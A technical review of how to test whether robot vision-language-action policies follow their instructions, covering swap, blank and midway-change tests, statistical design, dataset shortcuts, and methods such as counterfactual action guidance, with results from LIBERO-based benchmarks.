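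Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring goal use directly. They trained policies on relabeled goals at different distances, then tested them all with an ideal planner that always supplied a goal a fixed number of steps ahead, so the test was equally hard for every policy. Imitation policies trained on distant goals did much worse, even with only nearby goals at test time, while the performance of reinforcement learning policies dropped less. By the sensitivity measure described earlier, policies trained on more distant goals also responded less to the goal, relative to the state, even when the goal was nearby.

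They then tried to reverse the effect. They trained a second policy on nearby goals only, and penalised the main policy when its response to small changes in the state differed from the second policy's. The main policy also became more sensitive to its goal, although the penalty applied only to its response to the state. Success rose from 4% to 30% on a task with three cubes, and from 18% to 74% when the robot had to move one cube and leave the other two alone. On one button puzzle, however, the new method reached 15% and an older one 95%.

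These measurements need care at a decision point. Moving the goal a few centimetres within the left branch of a fork should not change the turn, so a policy that follows its goal perfectly can show almost no sensitivity there. At a fork, it is better to replace a goal on the left with one on the right and see whether the robot turns the other way. Zhou and colleagues' evidence is strongest where the action should change smoothly with the goal, as when an arm carries a cube to a target position.

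## Testing whether the trained agent follows its goal

A tester can check whether a finished agent follows its goal by blanking the goal, replacing it with nonsense, swapping it for another feasible goal in the same layout (such as one on the right of a fork instead of the left), or changing it midway through an episode. Blanking gives the weakest evidence, and passing a midway change gives the strongest. Unlike a goal-blind baseline, these tests don't need another training run.

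### Blanking the goal

The simplest test is to run the trained policy with an empty instruction. Fang and colleagues did this with the three VLAs from their object-removal experiment. The table gives success rates in percent. Its last row, from the audit of LIBERO's layouts, is the highest rate any policy could reach without an instruction.

| Policy, instruction blanked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average with instruction |
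|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 | 96.9 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 94.2 |
| Goal-blind ceiling | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 75 | |

OpenVLA-OFT scored within 6 points of the ceiling on this test, close to the 71.4% of Lian and colleagues' goal-blind baseline, so it can use nearly everything the scenes reveal about the goal. That doesn't prove it would ignore an instruction that contradicts the scene, since a policy might rely on the scene only when it has no other information.

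A low score with a blank instruction doesn't show that a policy follows its goal. π0 lost 72 points on LIBERO-Object when its instruction was blanked, even though the instruction adds no information there. When Fang and colleagues named a different object in such scenes, π0 touched that object in only 6.0% of trials. An empty instruction is probably just unfamiliar to a policy that has always received a sentence, and unfamiliar input can disrupt its movements whether or not it follows instructions.

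Blanking some instructions during training could make the empty instruction familiar to the agent. Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, as part of a method that amplifies the instruction's effect at test time. In one set of tasks, the rate of contact with newly named objects was 9.5%, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy. They conclude that dropping instructions in training weakens the policy's use of them, so this way of making the test fairer would make the agent worse at following its goal.

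Fei and colleagues also blanked OpenVLA-OFT's instructions and report significant degradation only on LIBERO-Long. That can't be right for LIBERO-Goal, where a policy that can't see the goal can succeed at most 10% of the time, and Fang and colleagues measured exactly 10%.

It helps to record what the policy does as well as whether it succeeds. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials with an empty instruction, and the grasps still centred on the object it had learned to pick up in that scene.

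### Nonsense and rewording

A nonsense instruction looks more like the policy's usual input. Jiang and colleagues wrote theirs by filling ten templates with random words. In one template, an object "fell off" another and landed on a third. In their milder random-noun version, the robot might be told to pick up a volcano and place it in a trophy. With random nouns, their four policies still completed the original task in 83.4% to 96.6% of episodes on LIBERO-Object, which is clear evidence that the scene was enough to determine the task.

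The random sentences had a larger effect, which could be mistaken for instruction following. For each policy, the next table compares this effect with that of Jiang and colleagues' target swaps on the same suite. GR00T N1.7 is a VLA from Nvidia, and the last two policies are world action models.

| Policy | Success, original instruction | Success, random sentence | Swap: went for the old object | Swap: went for the named object |
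|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 64.9% | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 52.8% | 96.5% | 1.3% |
| FastWAM | 100% | 87.0% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 49.2% | 96.3% | 1.8% |

Nonsense instructions cut LingBot-VA's success rate by half and FastWAM's only a little, yet the two policies disobeyed the swapped instruction almost equally often. A drop in success under nonsense instructions shows that the words affect a policy's movements, but not that the policy follows them.

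The choice of replacement instruction may also affect the result. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 with the paper's added guidance method still succeeded 96.2% of the time on LIBERO-Object. It succeeded only 5.4% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where a low score was unavoidable because it had no information about the task. Ordinary π0 with a blank instruction succeeded 26.8% of the time on LIBERO-Object. The guidance method may explain much of the gap between the two LIBERO-Object scores, but a tester should try more than one way of removing the goal.

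Many benchmarks test language by rewording the instruction, but the movement required stays the same, so a policy that ignores its instruction passes. *LIBERO-PRO* gave OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 three paraphrases of each LIBERO task and separately changed the colour, size or appearance of the objects, with 50 episodes per task. Neither change moved a policy's average on any suite by more than about 4 points, according to the results for individual tasks, which some of the printed averages don't match. The paper's introduction says that the models can't follow slightly rephrased instructions, but that fits only the tests that changed the task itself, where no policy succeeded more than 4% of the time on any task.

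Paraphrased instructions can test whether an agent uses its goal if it was trained on several goals in the same layout. π0.5 scored 97% on paraphrased LIBERO-Goal instructions. It could not have scored above 10% if it had ignored them, because the ten tasks share a layout. So it can match new wording to one of ten tasks it knows.

LIBERO-Plus rewrites instructions more heavily. Fei and colleagues had a language model add irrelevant context, change how much reasoning an instruction needs, or replace names with common-sense descriptions. For example, "push the plate" becomes "propel the flat surface used for holding food". They describe the ten policies they tested as largely insensitive to language, but success fell by 25.3 points on average and by 49.7 for OpenVLA.

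Some of that drop comes from how they built the test. They removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models solved, so the remaining instructions are harder than a random sample of rewrites. The original scores come from the full set of ordinary tasks.

The suites also limit what the scores can mean. Of the 1,537 language tasks, 410 come from LIBERO-Goal, and most of the others come from layouts with one goal. If the tasks within each suite are about equally common, a policy that never read its instruction could still reach

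(354 + 390 + 0.1 × 410 + 0.9 × 383) / 1,537 = 73.5%.

Only three of the ten policies scored clearly above this. A policy that scores 70% may ignore every instruction, or it may use them all and sometimes fail for other reasons.

### Swapping the goal

The swap test keeps the layout the same but gives the agent a different goal that is feasible in it. An agent that ignores its goal will now do the wrong thing, so this is the first test that can distinguish following the goal from repeating a habit.

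LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' benchmark, applies it to LIBERO's layouts in four suites. CF-Spatial has the 15 tasks from the object-removal experiment, with the usual target still in place. CF-Object has 10 tasks with a different object to pick up, CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each policy gets 50 trials per task.

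Fang and colleagues score each trial against two tasks. The "faithful" scores measure whether the gripper touched the instructed object and whether the robot completed the instructed task. The "biased" scores measure the same two things for the task that the policy learned in that scene. The averages over the four suites were:

| Policy | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the old target | Completed the old task |
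|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The second column alone doesn't show whether π0.5's 13.2% comes from failing to follow the request or from fumbling the object. The last column shows that fumbling is not the main explanation, because the robot competently did the old task in 60.9% of trials. Fumbling still plays a part, since π0.5 completed the old task in 93% of the trials in which it touched the old target, but the instructed task in only 43% of the trials in which it touched the instructed object.

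The difference is clearest in the real-robot trials with the identical cups and with the tape, mustard and Pringles. π0.5 succeeded on 4 of 20 requests for the left or right cup and on 5 of 20 for the mustard or the Pringles, but it failed for different reasons. In the cup scene, the robot picked up the usual middle cup 15 times without failing. In the other scene, it usually went for the right object but dropped or missed it in nine of 14 attempts. More demonstrations of grasping a Pringles tube might fix the second problem but would not help with the first.

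Contact is a loose measure of what the robot was trying to do. For π0 on CF-Spatial, the two contact rates sum to 108%, so it must have touched both objects in some trials, perhaps by brushing past one. Jiang and colleagues instead count a committed approach or an attempt to manipulate an object. Their two rates sum to at most 99.5% for each policy, which suggests that almost every trial clearly counts toward one rate or the other. By this measure, nearly all of π0.5's failures on LIBERO-Object were failures to follow the instruction, since it went for the named object in 13.0% of trials and completed the task in 11.5%.

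The changed tasks in *LIBERO-PRO* are harder to interpret because the benchmark can change the set of objects along with the instruction, and it reports only success on the new task. π0.5 averaged 2% on the benchmark's changed LIBERO-Goal tasks but 30% on the new tasks that Hou and Zhao added to the same suite. Without a score for the old task, we can't tell how much of the failure on *LIBERO-PRO* comes from habit and how much from unfamiliar scenes.

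A policy passes the swap test if, across all the goals in each layout, it pursues the instructed goal more often than a policy that ignores the goal could. Including goals that operators never demonstrated in that layout makes the test stricter, because a policy can otherwise use the instruction to select a memorised movement.

### Can the network's internals answer the question?

When a policy goes for the wrong object, the instruction may have been lost inside the network, or it may be present but have too little influence on the movement. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. They paired each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible targets and trained the probes to identify the instructed target. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning, although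 both policies rarely acted on the instruction when it gave a new target.

The probes' success isn't very surprising, because they used activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, and the instructions differed only in the name of the target. The network would almost have to erase that name for the probes to fail, so Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the target's identity isn't completely lost.

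They also found that π0.5's activations for these instructions grouped by target object before fine-tuning, but by scene in the middle layers afterwards. When they split the activations into 12 components, every component depended more on the scene and less on the target after fine-tuning, in every layer they analysed from the second onward. This fits the training data, in which each LIBERO-Object scene had one target.

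Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much of the input to the action module came from the instruction. The share for π0.5 was 26% to 28% on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet giving π0.5 random sentences as instructions cut its success on RoboTwin from 72.8% to 48.9%, so a small share doesn't mean a small effect. Jiang and colleagues don't claim a causal mechanism. A goal can be perfectly readable inside a policy that doesn't follow it, so a probe can't replace a swap test.

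### Changing the goal midway

None of these benchmarks changes the instruction during an episode. Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this by replaying recorded episodes. They recorded one successful LIBERO-Object episode per policy and, at each point where the policy planned its next movements, recomputed the plan with a different instruction and everything else unchanged. The plans changed most for random sentences, less for another object in the scene, and least for a noun that wasn't in the scene. But the robot never executed the new plans, and a changed plan doesn't necessarily move it toward the new target, since random sentences had the largest effect.

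Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on a real robot, though the instruction stayed the same throughout each trial. They trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for the reverse order, the robot often still placed the apple first. When they asked for the apple alone, it often added the banana too. Once the apple was on the tray, the tray looked exactly as it did halfway through the trained sequence, and the policy continued the sequence.

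A proper midway test could change the instruction at two different moments. Suppose the robot has picked up the bowl to put it in the drawer. If the tester changes the instruction to "put the bowl on the stove" before the arm sets off, a policy that goes to the stove has read its goal at the decision point. If the tester waits until the arm is halfway to the drawer, a policy that turns around has followed its instruction even though the picture now suggests the old goal, which is the strongest evidence of the four tests.

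If the robot fails to follow a goal that changes partway through an episode, the cause is unclear, because the recordings probably never show an arm changing direction. Many policies also plan several movements at once (15 steps in Fang and colleagues' real-robot setup) and finish them before reading the instruction again, so the tester has to allow for a delay. A robot that continues smoothly to the drawer seems to be ignoring the new goal, while one that hesitates in mid-air seems to have a policy that has never been in this position. For a policy with no memory, changing the goal is equivalent to starting an episode from that position with the new goal, so a builder can fix the problem by recording some demonstrations that start there.

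### A worked protocol

If a builder can run 240 swap trials, one reasonable design uses 40 layouts, with three goals per layout and two trials per goal. The three goals are the layout's usual training goal and two others that an operator has confirmed the robot can do. They should require different first movements, and completing one shouldn't complete another. The objects and the arm start in the same positions for all three. The tester records which goal the robot first commits to and which goal, if any, it completes.

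A policy that ignores its goal input can be right at most a third of the time on the full set of three goals. If the test uses only the two unusual goals, a policy that always pursued one of them would be right half the time, so the test needs a higher passing score.

If x of n trials succeed and p = x/n, the standard 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the policy commits to the instructed goal in 150 of the 240 trials: 76 of 80 for the usual goals and 74 of 160 for the unusual ones. Then p is 62.5% and the interval runs from about 56% to 69%, well above 33%. The policy uses its instruction, but it fails to pursue the instructed goal in more than half of the trials with unusual goals. If it completes only 100 of the 150 tasks it commits to, a third of those attempts fail through lack of skill.

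Fang and colleagues ran ten trials per instruction on their real robot, which supports much weaker conclusions. A result of 6 out of 10 gives an interval from 30% to 90%. The formula for this interval is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all n trials fail, a better rule is that the true success rate is probably below 3/n, or 6% for 50 trials.

A large number of trials can also make a result look more informative than it is. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded on 1,289 of LIBERO-Plus's 1,537 language tasks, with one attempt at each. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is narrow, 82.0% to 85.7%, but a policy could score about 73.5% on this test without reading the instructions.

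The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated trials of one task often aren't. When *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 scored between 88% and 98% on four tasks and 0% on the other six. Its average was 38% over 500 episodes. The formula gives an interval of ±4 points, but the 50 repeats of each task said nearly the same thing 50 times. Treating the ten task scores as the observations gives about ±35 points. The best use of 240 trials is therefore to cover many layouts with few repeats:

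| Design | Interval at 50% if all trials are independent | Interval at 50% if repeats always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layouts, 3 goals, 20 trials each | ±6 points | ±28 points |
| 20 layouts, 3 goals, 4 trials each | ±6 points | ±13 points |
| 40 layouts, 3 goals, 2 trials each | ±6 points | ±9 points |

Results for different goals in one layout may be related too, for example if a crowded table makes the robot fail whatever its goal. The safest method is to give each layout a single score and calculate the interval from the spread of those scores. If the 40 scores in the example had a standard deviation of 35 points, the interval would be 62.5% ± 11 points, which still excludes chance.

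The builder can add 80 trials with a nonsense instruction, two per layout, to see what the policy does by default, and another 80 in which the instruction changes midway. Two policies being compared should face the same layouts and starting positions. The confidence interval for the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as wide as for one score, so even if all trials are independent, 240 per policy are too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 9 points.

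## Shortcuts that survive a well-designed dataset

Even a dataset with ten balanced goals in every layout can leave a policy with little reason to use its instruction. Recordings for the ten goals start from the same picture but soon look different. Once the hand is moving toward the cup, for example, the operator's goal is clear from the picture, and a policy can finish the task by continuing the movement.

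### Leakage within an episode

Suppose ten equally common goals share a layout and each recording has 100 steps. For the first 10 steps the arm has barely moved, so the image is consistent with all ten goals. After that, the position of the hand reveals the goal, so the instruction is redundant in 90% of the training examples. A random batch of 120 frames contains about 12 in which the policy needs its instruction. H(g | o) is 3.32 bits in those frames and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.33 bits.

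A policy that receives more than the current picture needs its instruction even less. Joint positions can reveal a movement of a few millimetres that hardly changes the image, and past frames or actions show which way the arm has been going. For a policy that remembers the whole episode, the total has an exact limit. Let hₜ be everything the policy has seen and done before it chooses action aₜ. If the scene responds only to the robot's actions, then

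I(a₁; g | h₁) + … + I(a_T; g | h_T) = H(g | o₁) − H(g | whole episode) ≤ H(g | o₁).

With ten goals, the instruction can provide at most 3.32 bits over the episode, an average of 0.033 bits per step. A policy that sees only the current picture could need 3.32 bits at each of the 10 ambiguous steps, ten times as much in total.

*DeRail* (2026) tested policies by changing the instruction partway through LIBERO-Goal episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each policy completed the new task, by the step at which the instruction changed.

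| Policy | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| FastWAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

Every percentage matches a whole number of episodes out of 90, which suggests one episode for each ordered pair of the ten tasks. With 90 episodes, the margin of error would be up to about 10 points, much smaller than the decline.

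*DeRail* calls the failure trajectory hijacking because the arm completes or drifts toward another task. As with any instruction change midway through a task, the policy may be ignoring the new instruction, or it may not know how to do the new task from the arm's current position.

Some results suggest that policies can neglect the instruction partway through an episode. *DeRail* fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then switched to that instruction mid-episode. The robot often kept moving, and if the gripper was already close to an object, it tended to grasp it. Holding still takes little skill, so the image must have influenced the policy more than the instruction did. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) compares the movements that a policy plans from the same image under two different instructions.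 At step 0, the plans for one instruction rise toward the cabinet, and those for the other descend toward a bowl on the stove. At step 30, both sets of plans head for the bowl, and all 16 close the gripper. The policy still followed instruction changes that affected only the destination, presumably because it had not yet reached the point where the destination matters.

Other results suggest that policies can fail after a change of instruction partly because the arm is in an unfamiliar position. In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on 71 pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks that involve different objects. The policies succeeded 3% to 26% of the time after the instruction changed. When the researchers adjusted the policies' internal activations so that the arm returned to a position that the recordings covered for the new task, success rose to between 47% and 65% without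 retraining.

Both causes arise because no recording shows the hand near the cup while the instruction names the bottle.

These failures can occur without memory. *DeRail* discarded the policy's planned movements and cleared its stored context at each change of instruction, so past frames can't explain the results in the table. Memory and joint positions could still make the problem worse. To find out, a builder can train separate classifiers to predict the goal from frames throughout the episode, using images alone, images with joint positions, and images with past frames. The step at which each classifier becomes confident shows how long a policy with those inputs needs its instruction.

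### Adding decisions to an episode

If the goal changes midway, the instruction matters a second time. When the new goal is one of the nine others, the change raises the limit for a policy with memory by up to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, which nearly doubles it. If one in ten recordings that pass through a position near the cup has just switched to another goal, the uncertainty about the goal there rises from 0 to 0.79 bits, but a policy that always continues to the cup is still right 90% of the time. If half the recordings have just switched, the uncertainty is 2.6 bits and the policy is right half the time.

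The switch to a new instruction should come at different moments in different recordings, or the policy may learn when to expect it. Operators also take a moment to react, so if the label changes as soon as the operator hears the new instruction, the next few frames pair the new label with the old movement. The builder should therefore change the label when the arm changes direction.

Branching requires less recording, because the operator can put the arm near the cup and record only what follows. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, generate such branches automatically. They first measured how well policies follow a changed instruction on LIBERO-Goal by running each task, switching the instruction at sampled moments to each of the other tasks, and averaging the success rates. π0.5 scored 0.403, MolmoAct 0.295 and OpenVLA-OFT 0.252, although all three succeed more than 90% of the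 time when the instruction stays the same.

Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate from the policy's own predictions how much the instruction changes its action in each state, and pick the states where it changes least.
2. Choose a state from a demonstration of the new task at the same stage (before the grasp, carrying or placing) that the arm can reach by a short path.
3. Have a motion planner generate the movement between the two states, and train on it with the new instruction.
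4. Let the improved policy attempt the switches, and train it on its own successes.

This raised the score by about 10 points in simulation. In a real kitchen, the policy did 2.2 times as well as one fine-tuned only on human demonstrations. These gains include the effects of both the branches and the extra practice in the last step. The selection rule can also pick states where the instruction should have little effect because two tasks call for the same movement. A branch from such a state teaches the policy nothing about its goal.

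The number of branches grows quickly. Ten goals give 90 ordered pairs, and five switching moments per pair would require 450 branches before any repeats.

Giving extra weight to the ambiguous steps needs no new recordings. In the 100-step example, drawing frames from the first 10 steps nine times as often as the others would make them half of the training examples. This should help the policy choose a goal at the start. But because reweighting adds no new examples, it would probably do little for goal changes midway. It would also give the precise movements later in the task a smaller share of training. ReSteer avoids both problems by using a similar measure to decide where to add data.

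Builders can also break the goal into smaller pieces. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) randomly replaces task instructions in the training data with subtasks, small motions or commands that point to a place in the image, such as "pick up the object at [x, y]". One recording then contains many short goals instead of one long one. But H(a | o) still limits how much information the goal can add about the action. If every recording with the gripper around the cup continues by lifting it, the command "lift" adds no information at that point.

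### Movements tied to a scene

A policy can also memorise its training episodes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside fine-tuned VLAs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another model's internal activations from a dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. For π0.5's language model, the autoencoder used up to 100 of 2,048 features at each moment.

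Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many episodes, such as the gripper closing on an object. They call it memorised if it stays active through one episode or a few that look alike. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier on four statistics:

- the share of episodes in which the feature appears
- how often it switches on within an episode
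- how strong it gets
- how long it stays on

The classifier then sorted all the features and labelled 97.4% of the 7,175 from π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO as memorised. The share was 89.2% for π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, which has far more varied scenes and tasks, and 99.6% for OpenVLA on recordings from LIBERO-Goal.

The comparison between datasets is more informative than the percentages. The classifier labelled one LIBERO feature as memorised because it switched on only once per episode, but Swann and colleagues consider it general. It appeared in 73% of episodes, always in the first 20 steps. Counting features also doesn't show how much each one affects the robot, and a few general features may account for much of its behaviour. When the researchers strengthened a feature for lining up a grasp, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up in all three tasks they tried. Strengthening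 memorised features had mixed effects and sometimes seemed to replay memorised behaviour.

The study also provides little evidence about instructions. It averaged the activations over all of the model's input, which has hundreds of image tokens and about 20 text tokens, so it mostly measured how the model represents scenes.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue that fine-tuned VLAs store movements as fixed paths through space. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the last two layers of its action module while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. By their measure, the robot's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the current one 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm, and the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

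This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it sounds, because the last two layers of an action module are close to the motor commands. Overwriting them is almost the same as replaying the recorded movement, so we would expect the arm to go to the old position. Without the overwriting, the same policy went to the object's new position. The experiment shows more clearly what those layers contain than how the policy normally chooses where to go.

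Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. The words after "do not" still name a trained task, which is enough for a policy that uses its instruction only to select among trained tasks.

### Comparing predictions with and without the instruction

The training objective can be changed even if the dataset is fixed. LangForce, by Lian and colleagues, adds 64 learned tokens to the language model's input and passes only their activations to the action module. Each token can use only the input that comes before it. Training uses two branches. In the first, the order is picture, learned tokens, instruction, so the learned tokens contain information from the picture alone. In the second, the instruction comes before the learned tokens, so they can use both. Both branches learn to predict the operator's action, but the finished robot uses only the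 second.

Training minimises

0.7 × (action error with the instruction) + 0.3 × (action error without it) − 0.1 × R,

where R is meant to reward actions that help to identify the instruction. Lian and colleagues start from the ratio log [π(a | o, g) / p(a | o)], which is how much more likely the action becomes once the instruction is known. Averaged over the recordings, the true value of this ratio is I(a; g | o), so it depends on the data and no training method can raise it.

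What they compute is

R = log p(g | o, learned tokens) − log p(g | o),

with the learned tokens taken from the branch that sees only the picture. Those tokens can't contain anything about the instruction that the picture lacks. A perfect predictor would gain nothing from them, and R would average 0. Training can still raise R by making the model better at guessing the instruction from the picture, but that doesn't make its actions depend on the instruction.

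The method nevertheless raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, with 480 trials per policy. The difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 8.8 points, but the results support 11.3.) The improvement may come from the narrow connection between the language model and the action module, or from practice at predicting the instruction, which could help preserve the model's language skills. SimplerEnv can't show whether the policy follows instructions better. Its four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate and putting an eggplant in a basket, use different objects, so the policy can identify the task from the scene alone.

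Counterfactual Action Guidance, from Fang and colleagues, leaves the trained policy unchanged and combines two predictions when the robot acts:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without),

where a_with is the action predicted with the instruction, a_without is the action predicted from the picture alone, and ω sets the strength. With ω = 1, the result is the ordinary policy. Suppose the picture alone would move the hand 10 cm to the right, toward the usual object, and the instruction reduces this to 6 cm. With ω = 3, the hand moves 2 cm to the left. If the instruction makes no difference to the prediction, the hand moves 10 cm to the right whatever the value of ω.

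The simplest way to get a_without is to blank the policy's instruction. A builder can also train a separate model without instructions, or reuse the goal-blind baseline if they trained one for the audit. The table shows both versions on LIBERO-CF, in percent of trials.

| Policy | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
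| π0.5, blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5, separate model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blank instruction | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate model | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

With the separate model, π0.5 touched the instructed object 15.5 points more often and completed the instructed task 8.5 points more often. It also completed the old task 24.7 points less often, so the method reduced the old behavior more than it increased the instructed one. Similarly, OpenVLA-OFT did the old task about half as often but still almost never did the instructed one. On a real robot, the separate model raised π0.5's rate of contact with the instructed object by 9.4 points and its success rate by 17.2 points.

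*DeRail*'s method, Counterfactual Action Steering, applies the same idea to instructions that change midway. It pushes the action for the new instruction away from the actions for other tasks whose demonstrations passed close to the hand's current position. With one such task and a push of strength w, this is Fang and colleagues' formula with that task's instruction in place of the blank one and ω = 1 + w. When the instruction changed at step 25 of LIBERO-Goal, the method raised π0.5's success rate from 34.4% to 44.4%. On CALVIN, with changes between steps 15 and 21, it raised the rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. The method needs a list of the tasks that the robot might do and demonstrations of each.

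The researchers also fine-tuned the policy on successful steered runs, using what the robot did after each change of instruction. They report that this improved the policy more than fine-tuning on the same number of successes recorded without steering, including when the instruction changed later than it had in the training data.

*DIVA* changes the network so that it uses the instruction and the image to reduce the influence of image regions that seem irrelevant. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6 to 72.6. Those tests keep the original goal, so the gain doesn't show that the agent uses its goal input better.

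### What a pretrained model can supply

These methods could make a model depend on its goal in ways the data never showed. The bound I(a; g | o) ≤ H(g | o) applies to the recorded data, not to the network, so a different objective could lead even the drawer robot to use its instruction. But its recordings don't show how to "pick up the bottle", and an objective that only rewarded a different response to that instruction would accept any movement that differed from the first. The right movement has to come from recordings of other scenes or from what the model learned before its robot training.

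A pretrained vision-language model can connect the word "bottle" with the bottle in the picture, but that is often not enough for the robot to complete a task with an object absent from the fine-tuning data. On LIBERO-CF tasks with such objects, using the separate model to strengthen the instruction raised π0.5's rate of contact with the instructed object from 20.7% to 36.4%, but raised its success rate only from 6.9% to 10.3%.

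The model's prior knowledge also has to survive fine-tuning. *DeRail* reports that differences between tasks persist through π0.5's language model but become much weaker in its action module. Grant and colleagues made policies pursue a chosen goal without any instruction by editing the activations of the language model. This worked on four of the five VLAs they tested. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate action module like π0.5's and gained little from Fang and colleagues' method. Amplifying the instruction can help when the goal is still available after fine-tuning, as it seems to be in the other four models and in Jiang and colleagues' probes.

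Knowledge insulation is a training method meant to protect this knowledge by stopping the action module's errors from altering the pretrained model. Swann and colleagues compared π0.5 models fine-tuned on DROID with and without it. The classifier's median probability that a feature was general was 0.206 with insulation and between 0.179 and 0.190 without it. The difference is small, and this probability doesn't measure instruction following.

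One could test the pretrained model's contribution directly by fine-tuning two copies of the same policy on LIBERO-Object, one from pretrained weights and one from random weights, and applying Fang and colleagues' method to both. Each layout in the recordings has only one goal, so the copy with random initial weights could learn almost nothing from them about what a new instruction means in an old layout. If the method improved both copies equally, the improvement would have to come from something other than pretraining.
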